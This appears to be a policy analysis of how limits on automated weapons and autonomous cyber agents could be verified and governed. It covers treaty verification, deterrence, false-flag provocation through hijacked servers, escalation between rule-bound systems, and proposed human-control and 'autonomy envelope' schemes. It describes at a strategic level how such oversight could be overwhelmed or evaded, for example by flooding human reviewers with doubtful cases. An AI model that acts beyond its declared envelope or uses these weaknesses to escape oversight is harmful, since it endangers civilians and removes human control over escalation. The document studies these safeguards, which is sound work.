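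### Counting missiles and checking software

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Its inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched the other side destroy its stock (*The GPT Dilemma*, 2024). Inspectors sometimes needed instruments. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

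These treaties limited the weapons each side owned but did not restrict where it aimed them. In January 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but each side had to trust the other because neither could check, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Automated systems make the problem worse because the targeting rules may be the only difference between a restrained weapon and an unrestrained one, and one update can change those rules on a thousand drones overnight.

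Verifying software has been a problem even for inspectors' own equipment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors used neutron detectors that spent time in the host country's hands, so they had to check the detectors for tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that they mainly checked whether a detector responded to a known radiation source, and did little or no testing of its software for tampering. Software that selects targets is far more complicated than a neutron detector, so it would probably be harder to check.

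### What each kind of evidence would prove

An owner who wants an opponent to believe in a limit could offer several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would prove | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine | The government accepts the rule as a standard for its conduct | Leaders may drop the rule in a crisis |
| Inspection of the software | One copy contained the rule on one day | The owner may update it afterwards |
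| Tests before observers | One version kept to the limit in those scenarios | It may fail in others |
| Hardware limits | The weapon cannot reach or detect some targets | The owner may replace the part |
| Conduct in past crises | The limit held under those conditions | The next crisis may be worse |

Doctrine is the easiest evidence to produce, and therefore the weakest. It still has some value because a published rule shapes training and legal advice, and a government that breaks it has to explain why.

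Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A later check would reveal an update but not whether it mattered. The fingerprint would also have to cover the maps and target lists that the program loads, which need frequent changes. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, an AI data centre offers no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation. If the software is an AI model, even full access may not be enough to verify the limit. Fujimoto and Benz think methods for interpreting such models are too immature to produce evidence all experts would accept.

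Secrecy is another obstacle. INF inspections worked partly because inspectors could learn enough without seeing many other secrets. A target profile is itself a secret, because an opponent who knows the exact profile a ship's gun uses can build a missile that doesn't match it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, concluding that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. But his conclusion mainly concerns AI development on thousands of specialised chips, which takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, whereas a drone's targeting rule can fit on one chip.

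The results of a test held in front of observers soon go out of date. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) warn in *When AI Agents Attack* that an AI agent that passes a security assessment today may behave less safely in a different environment next month. Observers would trust a test more if they chose the scenarios themselves, but they would also learn which scenarios confuse the system.

Hardware limits, such as the short range of a ship's gun, are the best evidence of a limit because they depend least on the owner's intentions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a programmable version for AI chips. In a verification setting, a chip would let its owner run anything but could report what they ran, and the owner could stop the reports at any time. In an enforcement setting, the chip would block any use that broke the agreed rules. The proposal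 also includes a register of chips, random inspections for tampering, and logs of when each chip was switched off.

These measures suit a data centre better than a weapon, because inspectors could hardly visit a weapon during a war and its owner could replace the chip. Like any fixed check, a chip could enforce a list of permitted addresses but could not recognise a school by itself.

Past restraint is good evidence of a limit only if a system without one would probably have acted differently. Suppose an opponent gives even odds that the limit is real, and thinks a system without it would hit a civilian target in one crisis out of five. After one crisis without such a strike, the opponent should raise its estimate from 50 to about 56 per cent, and after five, to about 75 per cent. Few countries have five comparable crises, and each new version of the software makes the earlier record weaker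 evidence. In cyber conflict, the record is also hard to interpret. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict, including that it is hard to observe directly and that signalling intent is a problem.

### Whether an announced limit weakens deterrence

An opponent who believes in the limit knows which of its assets the system will not attack. If a system never strikes civilian ports, banks or factories, a government planning an invasion can load its troops at those ports and leave the banks and factories out of its expected losses.

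The usual reply is that a threat to destroy everything is hard to believe, because carrying it out would risk the same in return. Which argument is right depends on how much the opponent would lose and how likely it thinks the response is. In the following invented example, an attack is worth 50 units to the opponent, so a threat deters only if the expected loss is greater than 50.

| Threat | Loss if carried out | Chance the opponent gives it | Expected loss |
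|---|---|---|---|
| All targets, leaders decide | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Military targets only, automatic | 80 | 70% | 56 |
| The same, after the opponent shelters half its forces | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| All targets, automatic | 500 | 60% | 300 |

The limited threat deters the opponent when the unlimited one does not, but only until the opponent moves its forces. The last row weakens the case for a limit, because automation can make even a threat against cities believable by removing the leaders' chance to back down.

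The drawback is that the opponent has strong reasons to build the same system. The safety of each country's cities would then depend on both countries' software. If each system had a 1 per cent chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be about 18 per cent. A mistaken strike on military targets could also start a war, but both sides would still have cities to save by stopping.

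A government can avoid part of the dilemma by restricting the automated system to military targets while its leaders keep the power to order a wider response. An opponent who moves its forces out of the system's reach is then still exposed to a response ordered by those leaders. This is probably the most sensible arrangement for a country whose leaders are likely to survive the first attack, but it does not work for a system meant to act after they are dead.

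### Sheltering behind protected sites

Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, but an opponent's breach does not free the attacker from its own duties. A commander still has to weigh the military value of striking a launcher beside a hospital against the likely harm to civilians. A fixed rule replaces that judgement with a boundary on a map, which an opponent can learn and exploit.

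More accurate weapons leave an opponent less room to hide, because they allow smaller protected zones. Suppose a city of 300 square kilometres has 12 hospitals, spaced far enough apart that their zones do not overlap. If the system may not fire within 500 metres of a hospital, the zones cover about 3 per cent of the city. If inaccurate weapons force the owner to widen the distance to 2 kilometres, the zones cover half of it.

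Sheltering has drawbacks for the opponent too. It puts the opponent's own patients at risk and crowds its forces into a few known places, where they are easier to watch. The owner can reduce the benefit of sheltering by having the system refer these cases to a person, so that the zone protects a launcher only from an automatic reply. On a network, an opponent can shelter with fewer of these drawbacks by renting a command server from the company that hosts a hospital's records.

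### Staging an attack

Someone who knows the rule can also use it to make the system hit a third party. Suppose country A's software follows a counterforce rule and disables any military server that attacks A's power grid. Country C knows from the rule that it has to hijack a military server, so it breaks into one in country B and launches an attack from there. A's software disables B's server. This response stays within the limit because the server is a military target, but it starts the quarrel between A and B that C wanted.

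Average error rates are a poor guide to this danger because the attacker chooses the cases. If 1 per cent of disguises fool the system, an attacker who can try 100 independent ones has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect attribution to become more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals, and note that thousands of agents may act for one person without any clear outward sign of the connection.

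An owner can guard against provocation by forbidding counter-attacks on machines in third countries, or on any machine that might be hijacked, but attackers would then have a reason to work only through such machines. Loosening the rule would encourage provocation again, so the owner cannot solve both problems by adjusting it. Blocking the attack automatically and leaving any counter-attack to people avoids much of the difficulty, but makes the response slower.

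### Two responders that obey their own limits

Two systems can escalate without any deception. Suppose sides A and B each have software that may attack only military targets, and may cause at most half the damage it calculates its own side has suffered. Both programs count each hour that a civilian system is down as three, because harm to civilians is worse.

A faulty program from B shuts down one of A's radars for 16 hours. A's software responds by causing an 8-hour outage at a grid control centre that powers B's radars. If B's software also classifies the centre as military, it responds with a 4-hour outage, and the exchange dies down. But B may classify the centre as civilian, because it also supplies homes. B's software then counts the 8 hours as 24 and responds with a 12-hour outage at a port that handles A's ammunition. A classifies the port as civilian, because most of its cargo is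 food, and counts the 12 hours as 36.

| Reply | Both sides classify the targets as military | Each side classifies its own losses as civilian |
|---|---|---|
| A's first | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| B's first | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| A's second | 2 hours | 18 hours |
| B's second | 1 hour | 27 hours |

Both sides' records would show full compliance. In general, if the two sides disagree about a share q of the targets, each reply is on average 0.5 + q times as large as the one before, so the exchange grows if they disagree about more than half of the targets. Such disagreements are likely, because an attacker picks a target for its military use while the victim sees who has lost power or food.

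Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* likewise warns that using AI-enabled military platforms to retaliate could provoke an out-of-control spiral. A and B could prevent the spiral between them by agreeing in advance how to classify grids and ports. Either could also stop it alone by allowing its software one reply and requiring a person to approve the next.

### The agreements proposed in 2026

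In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discuss the danger of autonomous cyber agents. According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, which has the same title, they propose that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, set rules for reporting major incidents, and share tools for managing crises. Criminals and other non-state groups would not keep to such an agreement, according to the summary.

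The ban would protect many of the civilian systems that a counterforce limit is meant to spare, but it would be hard to verify because it covers only autonomous attacks. After a blackout, the victim would have to establish who caused it and that no person had chosen the target, and the second is almost impossible to tell from outside. A ban on all attacks on power grids would be easier to check, though governments would be less willing to sign it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity and that clear lines make success more likely. Neither reciprocity nor a clear line helps much if the victim cannot show that anyone crossed the line.

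*When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by writers from the same institute, suggests narrower pledges. It considers a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents unlikely because they would be so useful to states. Instead, it proposes that states promise not to use them against nuclear command systems and affirm that existing norms on infrastructure and civilian targets apply to these agents. The nuclear pledge would fill a gap in a counterforce limit, but it would not prevent an agent from accidentally spreading into a nuclear network, or a victim from wrongly concluding that one had.

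The two governments have so far agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents, which the American statement calls "SI" (super intelligence) incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts). Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats including uncontrollable agents. A hotline could help in the example of A and B if someone answered before the replies escalated. But the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, observed that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

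In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Bessent put it (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is looser, with the state news agency Xinhua reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Like the earlier nuclear pledges, the understanding limits who can make the decision but doesn't limit which targets they can choose.

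Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want the European Union to press for red lines on autonomous cyber operations against civilian infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command. High-risk uses would need political approval and a written risk assessment, and operators would have to monitor agents after deployment and be able to suspend them. This suits AI agents better than a single test before they enter service. However, the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, does not cover systems used only for military or national-security purposes, as they acknowledge, and those systems matter most here. They also think international limits will work only if credible deterrence backs them.

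*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada, contains the most detailed design. An operator would declare an "autonomy envelope" listing the actions its software may take alone, the equipment the software may never alter, and how long it may act before a person renews its authority. The software would have to ask a person, or fall back to a safer mode, if its time ran out, its confidence dropped too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders rose too high. Outside auditors could reconstruct each decision from protected logs, and operators would notify neighbours whom an action might affect.

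The paper is about defending networks such as power grids, mainly by blocking and isolating. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that even isolating a substation could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid and look hostile. Under their rules, any action that affects someone else's network is a reason to call a person, which would rule out nearly all automatic counter-attacks. In the case of A and B, these rules would have stopped the exchange before A's first reply.

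The thresholds depend on the software's own estimates, though. If an outdated map leads it to classify a hospital's server as an attacker's, it will probably also misjudge the harm to outsiders. An attacker could also flood the operator with doubtful cases. If 600 arrive in an hour and each takes five minutes to judge, the operator needs 50 people on duty. Without them, the software has to stay in its safer mode while the attack continues.
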